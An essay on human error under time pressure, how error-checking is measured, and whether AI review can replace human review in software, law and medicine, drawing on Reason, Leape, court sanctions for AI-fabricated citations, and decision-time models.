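# Human error under limited attention and time, and whether automation can replace human checking

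## Errors, checks and the question of replacing people

A check is an examination of finished or proposed work, meant to find errors before they take effect. Pharmacists check prescriptions, senior lawyers check what junior lawyers draft, patent examiners check applications against earlier inventions, and programmers check one another's code before it goes into a product. People still do much of this work, usually with less time than they would like, and they let some errors through. When the work grows faster than the number of people able to check it, someone proposes that a machine do the checking. Both the machine and the people it would replace will make errors, so those who object that the machine will get things wrong need to compare the error rates of both.

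Software companies have faced this choice early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each of them merged within a year. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without a comment held at around half.

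It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues concede that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps in software development: one regards human review as the bottleneck, and the other wants a person accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every change. Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company, and those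 who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some benefit.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The standard vocabulary for human error comes largely from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, in his book *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors by what the person intended. If the plan was right but the person carried it out wrongly, the error is a slip when an action goes wrong or a lapse when memory fails. If the actions went as planned but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake.

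In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake, because the physician applied the wrong rule. A junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake, because he had no rule to apply.

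Slips and lapses also need different remedies from mistakes. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises employers that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which occur in familiar tasks that a skilled person can do without concentrating. Better design of the task or equipment makes them rarer. Training does help against mistakes, which tend to occur when people meet something new or never learned the right procedure.

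For anyone designing a check, the more important difference between slips and mistakes is how easy they are to detect. Reason writes, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, that mistakes are much harder to detect because it is not always obvious what the right plan would have been. They can go unnoticed for a long time, and people may still argue about them afterwards. Of the two prescriptions, the tenfold overdose stands out to any pharmacist or computer program that has the usual dose range. The unadjusted antibiotic is an ordinary dose, and only a checker who knows both the state of the patient's kidneys and the rule about them can see that it is wrong. A check can therefore catch most slips but very few mistakes, and a single figure for "errors caught" will not show the difference.

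People who check work also make mistakes. According to Reason, they are more likely to miss a defect when something interrupts them before they reach it, when they are tired, preoccupied or in a hurry, or when they do not expect a problem there. They may also miss a defect right beside one they have already found.

### Two ways of explaining error

Reason (2000), in the *British Medical Journal* essay *Human error*, contrasts two ways of explaining errors. The person approach attributes them to individuals being forgetful, inattentive, careless or poorly motivated. Its remedies are therefore poster campaigns, additional procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. The system approach assumes that people are fallible and that errors will occur even in the best organisations. It attributes errors to conditions such as understaffing, time pressure or confusing equipment, and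 its remedies are to change those conditions and build defences that catch errors or limit the harm.

Reason grants that the person approach, which blames individuals for errors, is emotionally satisfying, suits managers who would rather not examine the institution, and is legally convenient, at least in Britain. He argues against it from the pattern of errors. One analysis of aviation maintenance judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. The best people sometimes make the worst errors, and the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the incidents, which suggests that poor signal placement contributed more than poor driving.

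James Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer (an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a nurse, a written procedure) has holes that open, close and move. Harm usually requires holes in several layers to line up. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, builders and managers, which may lie dormant for years.

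This model gives some support to both sides of the argument over replacing people. If human attention is unreliable by nature, an automatic layer that never tires is an obvious addition. But that layer depends on its designers' decisions, and Reason's examples of latent conditions include untrustworthy alarms. He also holds that human variability is one of a system's most important safeguards. The organisations with the best safety records, including air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers, stay safe because their staff constantly make small adjustments. The case for removing a person therefore depends on the errors they correct as well as the errors they make.

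### Medicine and the expectation of perfection

Medicine, on one influential account, had gone furthest in the other direction. *Error in Medicine* (Leape, 1994) argued that medical schools and hospitals trained doctors to expect error-free practice of themselves. Lucian Leape, a paediatric surgeon who had moved into health policy, had worked on a study of patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984. Nearly 4% had suffered an injury from their treatment that prolonged their stay or left a measurable disability, and errors accounted for 69% of those injuries.

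Leape thought the staff were probably among the most careful professionals in society. In one intensive care unit, observers counted an average of 1.7 errors per patient per day out of about 178 actions, so the staff were getting roughly 99% of them right. This still troubled Leape because a 1% failure rate, though creditable for humans, is far higher than the aviation or nuclear power industries would tolerate.

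Leape wrote that doctors come to see an error as proof of a personal flaw, a lack of care or effort. He called the resulting approach to prevention the perfectibility model. It assumes that properly trained and motivated people will make no errors, and it relies on training and punishment. If a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient, for example, the usual response is to urge or retrain the nurse to double-check identities. Someone may mention that the nurse had an unusually large case load that day, but few will ask whether large case loads are causing other errors. Even fewer will question a system in which safety depends on one person's inspection at the last moment. Leape noted that industry had long since stopped relying on that kind of inspection, and he thought that bar codes like those used at supermarket checkouts would probably work better.

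Perfectionism also keeps errors and injuries from being recorded. Harvard Chan School's *How Lucian Leape inspired a patient safety movement* recounts the death of Betsy Lehman, a newspaper reporter, from a fourfold overdose of chemotherapy in the month the paper appeared. The hospital dismissed, reprimanded or put on probation some of its staff, and Leape objected in the *Boston Globe* that punishment would drive clinicians to cover up errors. The same attitude may have lowered the New York figures. In *Making Healthcare Safe*, Leape (2021) recalls that some of the physicians reviewing the records were reluctant to call an injury an "adverse event" where they saw no error, because they heard the term as an accusation, and he believes the study undercounted adverse events.

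Leape's description of the culture has held up fairly well. Physicians interviewed for *The professional culture among physicians in Sweden* (2018) still described being expected to be flawless, and found it a burden. His remedy has had mixed results. In anaesthesia, which redesigned its equipment and procedures early, estimated deaths fell from one in 10,000–20,000 operations to fewer than one in 200,000, though other things in medicine also improved over that period. Across health care as a whole, *A Physician-Driven Patient Safety Paradigm* (2025) cites a review of 76 evaluations which concluded that patient safety had not measurably improved in 15 years. Reason and Leape may be right about why people err even if not every programme based on their ideas has worked. But anyone who uses their arguments to propose an automated check should still provide some evidence that this particular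 check catches errors.

### Measuring a check

That evidence comes in a few standard quantities. In an invented example, a checker, human or machine, goes through 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain an error. Prevalence is the share of items that contain an error, here 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker catches. At 80% sensitivity, the checker catches 16 of the 20 errors and misses four. Specificity is the share of correct items that the checker passes. At 95% specificity, the checker passes 931 of the 980 correct documents and raises false alarms on the other 49.

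| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Passed | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 flags, 16 are right, or about one in four. People often find this surprising in a checker with such respectable scores. The reason is that correct documents outnumber faulty ones by 49 to one, so that even a small rate of false alarms among them swamps the true catches. Writing *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *p* for prevalence, the share of flags that are right is

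*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)),

which here is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. Prevalence matters a great deal in this formula. Give the same checker a pile in which 20% of the documents contain errors, and four flags in five are right. At a prevalence of 0.2%, only about one in 32 is.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. The checker in the example judges 947 of 1,000 documents correctly. A checker that passed every document without reading it would be right on 980 and catch no errors.

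There is also a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, because most checkers can catch more errors by flagging more freely, but then they raise more false alarms. Many systems deliberately err towards false alarms to be safe, but Reason warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems. The right balance depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do, and who has time to deal with the flags.

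### Who checks whom

Either a person or a machine can do the work, and either can check it, which gives four arrangements.

The oldest kind of check is one person checking another's work. Nurses and pharmacists often catch errors in doctors' drug orders before the drug reaches the patient, and cockpit crews check each other in much the same way. Leape cites a study of an overseas flight on which a human error or an instrument fault occurred about every four minutes, and the crew promptly noticed and corrected every one. In traditional code review, engineers also check each other's work.

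A person who checks a machine's output is the last safeguard against errors made by someone else's system. Developers who review AI-written code are in this position, as are lawyers whom the courts expect to verify what an AI tool has drafted. The typical risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning from it, instead of examining the work oneself.

A machine can also check a person's work. Airlines use computers to scan flight recordings for excessive speed on approach and heavy landings. Leape wanted hospital ordering systems that would not let a physician enter a lethal overdose or prescribe a drug to which the patient has a known allergy. A block like this that the person cannot dismiss is called a hard stop. Other systems only warn, so the outcome depends on whether the person heeds the warning. Machines can also sort work for people. If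 a reader in the example above opened only the 65 flagged documents, she would not have to read the other 935, but nobody would see the errors in four of them.

Finally, one machine can check another's work. By the end of the period that He and colleagues studied, the company labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored and used an AI reviewer on most changes. It had also begun to let some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval, so no person examined them before they took effect.

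## Whether critics of AI delegation assume that effort prevents error

Critics of letting one machine check another without human review object that the machines will let through mistakes a person would have caught. Defenders can reply that the critics forget that people miss mistakes too. On this view, the critics hold the same perfectibility model that Lucian Leape found among doctors, and compare the machine with a checker who reads every line and never tires.

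Critics of AI delegation have made several different arguments, and most of them do not depend on the belief that effort prevents error. If they did, much of the criticism would fail.

### What "they should have checked" can mean

Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, and a critic says she should have checked it. The critic may mean that people can avoid such errors if they try. Or the critic may mean that because the lawyer signed the brief, she should answer for the error whether or not she could have avoided it. The critic may also mean that people make fewer errors of this kind than AI does, or make errors that others notice more easily.

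Critics of AI delegation have to assume that effort prevents error only if they think that trying is enough. We often hold people answerable for things they could not have prevented. For example, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does on the job, even if the employer took every reasonable care in hiring and training. Critics can also compare people with AI without assuming that people are careful, since one poor checker can still be better than another.

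Whether an AI tool's work ends up with more errors than a person's depends on how often each makes errors and how often a reviewer catches them. In an invented example, a junior lawyer gets four citations in 100 wrong, and the partner who reviews his work catches three of them because they look odd, so one error remains. An AI tool gets only two in 100 wrong, but its errors are so plausible that the partner catches only a quarter of them, leaving an average of 1.5 per 100. If *e* is the error rate and *s* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, the share of citations still wrong after review is *e*(1 − *s*). A critic could therefore accept that the tool makes half as many errors and still prefer the junior lawyer, without assuming that he is especially careful.

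### Lawyers who did not check

Judges now regularly punish lawyers for failing to check what an AI tool wrote, which may reflect a belief that effort prevents error. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases in 2025 that involved AI-induced fabrications, misquotations and similar faults, and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were free of such faults, so these counts do not give an error rate.

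In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500. The opinion by Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in one reply brief. The judges concluded that Hersh had used AI to draft much or all of the brief and had checked none of it. They saw no reason to doubt that she first learned of the errors from the court. They faulted her for not checking and for answering evasively afterwards. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the court searched for the summaries she described and did not find them.

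Elrod added that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction. The court also leaves some room for honest error, noting that an admonition may be enough when the lawyer did not act intentionally, had not offended before and has apologised. Elrod accepts that AI can be helpful if lawyers use it carefully. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. It dropped the idea and reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to review their filings for accuracy.

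The Sixth Circuit was harsher a month later. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, describes more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and both jointly to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges made no express finding that AI had produced the citations. They had asked the lawyers, who refused to say. Borrowing from a California decision, Judge Bush wrote that no court filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

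A footnote limits this apparent demand for perfection by showing that the court was not punishing every slip. Bush left typos and sloppy citations out of the count because they could come from simple carelessness in drafting, and noted that including them and other arguable errors would have made the total much higher.

The court also relied on two separate powers. Under Rule 38 of the appellate rules, it can make a party pay the other side's fees and costs for a frivolous appeal, even if the frivolousness was inadvertent. The $15,000 penalties came from the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, which the Sixth Circuit can use only if it finds bad faith or something tantamount to it. A lawyer may therefore have to compensate an opponent under Rule 38 for an innocent error, without any assumption that the lawyer could have avoided it.

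Bush's reason for the size of the fines is closer to the belief that effort prevents error. He wrote that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", as the continuing stream of cases showed. A larger fine can only prevent errors if lawyers can do something to avoid them. They might cite fewer cases, change tools or take on less work rather than concentrate harder. But fining them is still the remedy that James Reason associated with the person approach to error, and the continuing stream of cases might equally be a sign that fines do not work very well.

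### The plea of time pressure

Lawyers caught with invented citations most often blame their assistants, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. James A. Johnson's explanation bears more directly on human limits. *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reports that Johnson, who was defending a client in a federal drug case in Alabama, was at an out-of-state hospital looking after a relative recovering from surgery when he learned that the court had moved up his client's conference. "Under time pressure and difficult personal circumstance", as he put it, he passed over the state bar's research service and used an AI plug-in for Microsoft Word on his laptop. He said he had not realised that the plug-in could invent cases.

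Judge Terry Moorer was unmoved and fined Johnson $5,000 in *United States v. McGee* (October 2025). He found the misconduct "more than mere recklessness", as Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings* reports, and wrote that inserting bogus citations "is not a mere typographical error". The Sixth Circuit later quoted the order in *Whiting* to reject the idea that genuine citations elsewhere in a brief make up for fake ones.

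Moorer could hold the lawyer responsible for filing an unchecked brief without believing that a tired man in a hospital could have checked it as carefully as a rested one in an office. A lawyer who has no time to check a citation can leave it out or ask the court for more time.

Judges do distinguish haste from dishonesty. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces an order in which another Alabama federal court found that a lawyer's false statements were intentional and repeated. The court contrasted them with "isolated lapses in judgment attendant to unreasonable haste or excusable neglect", a distinction that counted against him.

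In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, had used AI to draft a brief and submitted it with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The court treated a lawyer as responsible for the statements he presents to it "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". It limited the sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences Renfer had already suffered.

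### Reasonable inquiry and reading every case

As written, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs papers filed in federal trial courts, is more forgiving than *Whiting*. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in law, to the best of her knowledge and belief, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The standard is objective, so a lawyer acting in good faith can still break the rule. But the committee that revised the rule in 1983 noted that what is reasonable may depend on how much time the signer had to investigate.

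This rule is for people with limited time, but the demand that a lawyer personally read every authority doesn't take limited time into account. If a brief cites 40 cases and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the lawyer needs nearly seven hours to read them, whether the deadline is a month away or tomorrow morning.

Both standards, however, concern what the lawyer does, and neither requires an error-free result. A lawyer who reads all 40 cases and misunderstands one has done what *Whiting* requires. How much the reading helps depends on the kind of error. She can expose an invented case just by looking it up, which takes a minute or so. She can expose an invented quotation by searching the opinion for it. If the brief misstates what a real case decided, she has to read the opinion and work out what it decided, and she may get that wrong.

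A brief check would sometimes have been enough to catch the error, as in the case of Edward May. *Sanctions Order Against Edward Eugene May, II* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2026) describes how May put source material into ChatGPT to get an outline, then fed the outline into a second AI tool. He repeated the process until he had a draft he liked, then edited it without thoroughly checking the quotations. Two of them did not exist, which he could have discovered by searching two opinions for two sentences. The judge reprimanded May publicly but did not fine him, because he had admitted what he did and apologised.

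A modest effort, then, would very probably have prevented errors like May's, and saying so doesn't assume that people can be perfect. But the errors seem to be changing. Elrod observes that they now often involve false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than wholly fake cases. If that trend continues, checking that a case exists will catch a smaller share of the errors, and lawyers will have to do more of the slow reading they are most likely to skimp on when short of time.

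Among writers on legal practice, the New York lawyer Lorenzo Rovini comes about as close as anyone to claiming that effort prevents error. In *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (2026), he writes that these filing errors are in most instances preventable with a basic understanding of the tools and "a disciplined approach to verification". Lack of effort is a fair diagnosis in the case he analyses, where the defence cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings, more than half of them after it knew of the problem.

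But Rovini says "most", and he goes beyond telling lawyers to be careful. He recommends that they pull the original source for every case, check each quotation and have a supervisor sign off in writing. Supervisors can also miss errors, and invented cases have sometimes got past several lawyers before reaching court.

Calvert's argument in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) is mainly about responsibility. He writes that a senior partner should always review the work of junior associates, and that the same personal accountability should apply to a lawyer who hands work to an AI system. He calls independent verification a basic task, but he does not assume that telling lawyers to do it will work. He has been repeating that warning since 2023, and in January 2026 he and his colleagues correctly predicted that they would have to give it again.

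### Critics who start from human limits

Several critics of AI in medicine think people are too fallible to supervise the machine, which is the opposite of the assumption they are accused of making.

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that hospitals expect doctors both to use AI to reduce errors and to know when the AI is wrong. Doctors can err by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, and often cannot see how the system reached its recommendation. Myers calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. He and his co-authors cite research in which people judging a bad outcome that involved AI consistently considered the physician more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator.

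The paper calls the attitude behind this superhumanisation, the belief that doctors have extraordinary mental, physical and moral capacities. It closely resembles the expectation of faultlessness that Leape described 30 years earlier, except that doctors are now expected to be faultless about the machine's work as well. The paper argues that hospitals should take over part of the burden. They could provide checklists for judging AI advice, track when following it turned out well or badly, and let doctors practise on simulated patients.

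Part of Patil's argument is a prediction that doctors who constantly second-guess themselves will burn out and make worse decisions. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, she acknowledges that she is extrapolating from general research on organisational behaviour. This is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how many more errors to expect.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in *JAMA*, that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable way to keep AI safe. They propose designing the systems to make better use of the vigilance clinicians do have. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, go further and call clinician review a flawed solution. In their example, a doctor performing a thyroid ultrasound sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for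 cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, she has to document and justify the decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

The American drug regulator, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what medical AI produces. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this policy relies on clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention. It works as a final safeguard only if they can reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for their patients.

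Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, had already made this argument about government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms, including those used in decisions about criminal defendants or welfare claimants. He concluded from the evidence that people cannot do the job these policies give them. He thought the requirement could also do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

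*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay by Adam Stein that also credits three AI tools in its byline, applies the point to ordinary users outside medicine and government. Stein thinks the larger risk is that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right, a tendency that researchers have studied in trials of automation bias. He argues that skipping the check is often efficient rather than lazy, because checking an answer can take longer than generating it. This is an argument from bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited time and information. Yet his remedy is to keep expecting people to verify things independently, and he does not explain where they will find the time.

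These arguments are also a problem for anyone who wants to keep AI out. If doctors are too busy to catch the machine's errors, they are presumably too busy to catch all of their own. Human limits are a good reason not to rely on a person to supervise a machine, but they do not show that the person would do better without it. Showing that requires error rates for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

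### A defence of delegation, with conditions

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026), a software engineering professor in Athens, complains that people call delegation irresponsible or immoral when the delegate is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence), though managers have always delegated work. He thinks much of the resistance has the marks of a moral panic, in which people judge a new technology by its most alarming failures and discount its benefits. Spinellis accuses critics of paying too much attention to the machine's errors. This resembles the charge that they believe people could avoid error by trying, but he does not make that charge.

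In his own case for delegation, managers delegate because their time, attention and expertise are limited. They hand over the work but remain accountable for it, so they have to specify the result, give the delegate no more authority than it needs, monitor progress and verify what comes back.

Spinellis bases his warnings on cases of delegation between people. At Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995, the trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both his trades and the back office that should have checked them, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. When Boeing had outside suppliers build major sections of its 787 airliner, it lost some of its ability to see and fix problems at their source, and the programme ran nearly three years late.

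He would let AI agents do work that is bounded, observable, reversible and objectively testable. Drafting, classifying, searching and changing code qualify when a failure would do limited harm and a competent person can review the result. He would not give agents final responsibility for safety-critical decisions, legal or employment judgements, or irreversible financial transactions. He also excludes important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess.

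These conditions exclude much of what critics worry about. Spinellis defends delegation but accepts several of the critics' points, including the comparative objection that AI errors are harder to notice. He writes that people have learned to recognise inexperience and evasion in one another, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An agent can also repeat a small misunderstanding thousands of times before anyone looks.

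It also exposes a weakness in Spinellis's proposal, because the conditions rely on a competent person to review much of the work, and he doubts that people are well equipped to review AI agents. Objective tests, spending limits and reversible actions reduce how much depends on the reviewer. Where these are unavailable, he is relying on the same vigilance that Adler-Milstein and colleagues consider unreliable.

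Spinellis also worries about lost skill. He writes that a professional who delegates all analysis may gradually lose the ability to do it, and then the ability to judge it. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, similarly asks in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) whether lawyers who have always had AI will know to stop and think a problem through.

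Patrice is especially wary of products that do a legal job from start to finish. In WYSU's (2026) version of the same NPR report, he says that mistakes happen when the intermediate steps are hidden, and that even people who are "well-meaning and not lazy" will miss things because they took no part in the process. This directly rejects the belief that effort prevents error. The objection about skill doesn't depend on that belief either. An organisation might accept that its staff make more errors than the machine and still want them to practise, so that somebody can tell when the machine has gone wrong.

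### Whom the charge fits

The charge that critics assume effort prevents error applies to anyone who treats an AI error as sufficient reason to keep a person on the job without asking how often the person errs. It also applies to some of the language around the court cases, especially the hope that larger fines will make lawyers careful. It does not apply to the duty to verify citations itself, because looking up a case is an easy and fairly dependable way to find out whether it exists. It also does not apply to Patil, Adler-Milstein, Toro-Tobon or Green, who all argue that people cannot be vigilant enough.

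Some supporters of AI delegation rely on the assumption that effort prevents error. A hospital does this when it installs an AI tool and expects a busy doctor to catch its errors, as does a company that lets agents write its code on the understanding that an engineer will read all of it. Both need the reviewer to be dependable, whereas a critic who says a lawyer should have checked needs only the weaker claim that more care would have caught more errors. How many more depends on the task and how much time the person had.

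## What more time and effort can and cannot correct

Extra time usually helps checkers, but they tend to catch fewer errors with each additional minute, and they miss some errors however long they look. Economists have studied when it makes sense to stop checking, and psychologists have studied how accuracy improves with time.

### Choosing how carefully to look

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, objected to economic theories in which people know all their options, work out the consequences of each and choose the best. Real people rarely have the time or information to do this, and even with both they often could not do the calculations. Simon's alternative, which starts from these limits, became known as bounded rationality.

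Simon thought that people satisfice, meaning that they set a standard for what is good enough, consider options one at a time and take the first that meets it. They raise the standard if good options turn up easily and lower it if none do. For example, a partner reviewing a brief might look up every case she does not recognise and trust the rest. She will then miss an error about a familiar case, but she could not have known which familiar case to look up without looking up all of them.

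Satisficing does not settle how high the standard should be. In 2003 the macroeconomist Christopher Sims offered a way to work it out, which he called rational inattention. He treated attention as a scarce resource and measured it with the mathematics that engineers use for communication channels. In the version that economists now commonly use, a person chooses how closely to look so as to maximise

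E[*u*(*y*, *x*)] − *λ* · *I*(*x*; *y*).

Here *x* is the true state of the item (faulty or correct), *y* is the checker's verdict, and E[*u*(*y*, *x*)] is the average payoff from giving verdict *y* when the true state is *x*. *I*(*x*; *y*) is the mutual information between the two, the amount by which the verdict reduces uncertainty about the item, and *λ* is the amount subtracted from the payoff for each unit of information. The person maximises the average payoff from his verdicts minus this deduction for the attention they require. Sims began with a fixed limit on information instead of a deduction for each unit, but the trade-off is much the same.

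Suppose half of a pile of documents are faulty, and a right verdict is worth *k* more to the checker than a wrong one. If he gets a share *e* of the verdicts wrong, his average payoff, less the cost of attention, is

*k*(1 − *e*) − *λ*[ln 2 − *H*(*e*)],

where ln 2 is his uncertainty before looking and *H*(*e*) = −*e* ln *e* − (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the error rate that suits him best:

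*e* = 1/(1 + exp(*k*/*λ*)).

If *k* is twice *λ*, he accepts an error rate of 11.9%. Doubling the stakes reduces this to 1.8% and tripling them reduces it to 0.25%, but no finite stake reduces it to zero. He could make fewer errors, but the extra effort would outweigh the benefit to him.

When faulty documents are rare, he may do best not to look at all. At the 2% prevalence of the earlier example, passing everything unread is wrong only 2% of the time, which is lower than the 11.9% error rate he was willing to work for. This assumes that a miss is no worse for him than a false alarm. If a miss is far worse, he will start looking at a lower prevalence.

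The error rate that suits the checker may not suit anyone else, because the checker puts in the effort of looking while a patient or client usually suffers most of the harm from a miss. Bonuses, fines and the threat of dismissal all raise *k*, so the theory predicts that they will reduce errors.

### How accuracy grows with time

The theory of rational inattention accounts for the attention that information requires but does not describe how a person collects it. Psychologists often describe that process with the drift-diffusion model. *The Drift Diffusion Model*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that the model assumes a person choosing between two options gathers evidence over time, keeps a running total of the difference in evidence between them, and stops when the total passes a threshold.

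Let *x* now be that running total, positive when it favours the right verdict. It starts at zero, and over each short interval d*t* it changes by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*.

The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence for the right verdict arrives, *s* now stands for the amount of noise instead of sensitivity, and d*W* is a random push that averages zero. The checker gives the right verdict if *x* reaches +*a* first and the wrong one if it reaches −*a* first.

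The error rate comes from a short piece of algebra. Consider the quantity exp(−2*vx*/*s*²). The drift tends to lower it and the noise tends to raise its average, and the factor 2*v*/*s*² makes these two effects cancel exactly, so its average stays at its starting value of 1. When the checker stops, the quantity equals exp(−2*av*/*s*²) if he is right and exp(2*av*/*s*²) if he is wrong. Therefore

(1 − *e*) exp(−2*av*/*s*²) + *e* exp(2*av*/*s*²) = 1,

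and solving for *e* gives

*e* = 1/(1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²)).

The mean time *T* follows from the drift. Because *x* grows by *v* per unit of time on average, its average value when the checker stops is *vT*. That value is also *a*(1 − *e*) − *ae*, since he ends at +*a* when right and at −*a* when wrong. Hence

*T* = (*a*/*v*)(1 − 2*e*) = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give equivalent formulas in a different notation, along with more general ones for a checker who starts out leaning towards one answer.

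With *v* and *s* both equal to 1, thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 give error rates of 11.9%, 1.8% and 0.25%, and mean times of 0.76, 1.93 and 2.99. The error rates match those in the example about stakes because the two formulas have the same form. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 adds 1.17 units to the mean time and removes about ten errors per 100 verdicts. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds almost as much time but removes only between one and two errors per 100.

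A person with a queue of items therefore has a reason to stop early. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), Bogacz, Brown and colleagues proved that some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the rate of correct answers. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on the delay before the next item arrives. With *v* = *s* = 1 and a delay of 10 units, the best threshold is about 1.45, and about 5% of answers are wrong. With a delay of only 1 unit, the best threshold falls to about 0.4, and 31% are wrong. This measure counts a wrong answer only as lost time, so it suits a quiz better than a hospital pharmacy, where an error can harm a patient.

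### What "be careful" changes

In the diffusion model, a person can become more accurate by raising the threshold (*a*), which is how much evidence they require before answering, or by getting better evidence (*v*). Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, separate the two with three experiments. Harder material lowered the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate changed the threshold. By this account, a manager who tells staff to be careful raises their threshold but does not improve their evidence.

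Later experiments have often found the same. *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* reports that children raised their thresholds when asked to be accurate, and it gives good evidence that their drift did not change. In *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing*, people judging spoken sentences also set higher thresholds when asked to be accurate. Their drift depended on whether the sentence was plausible.

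Researchers still dispute how clean this separation is. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* lists several studies in which instructions about speed or accuracy also appeared to change the drift. Rewards may change it too. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* reports gains in both. A higher threshold alone could not produce this result, because it makes people slower.

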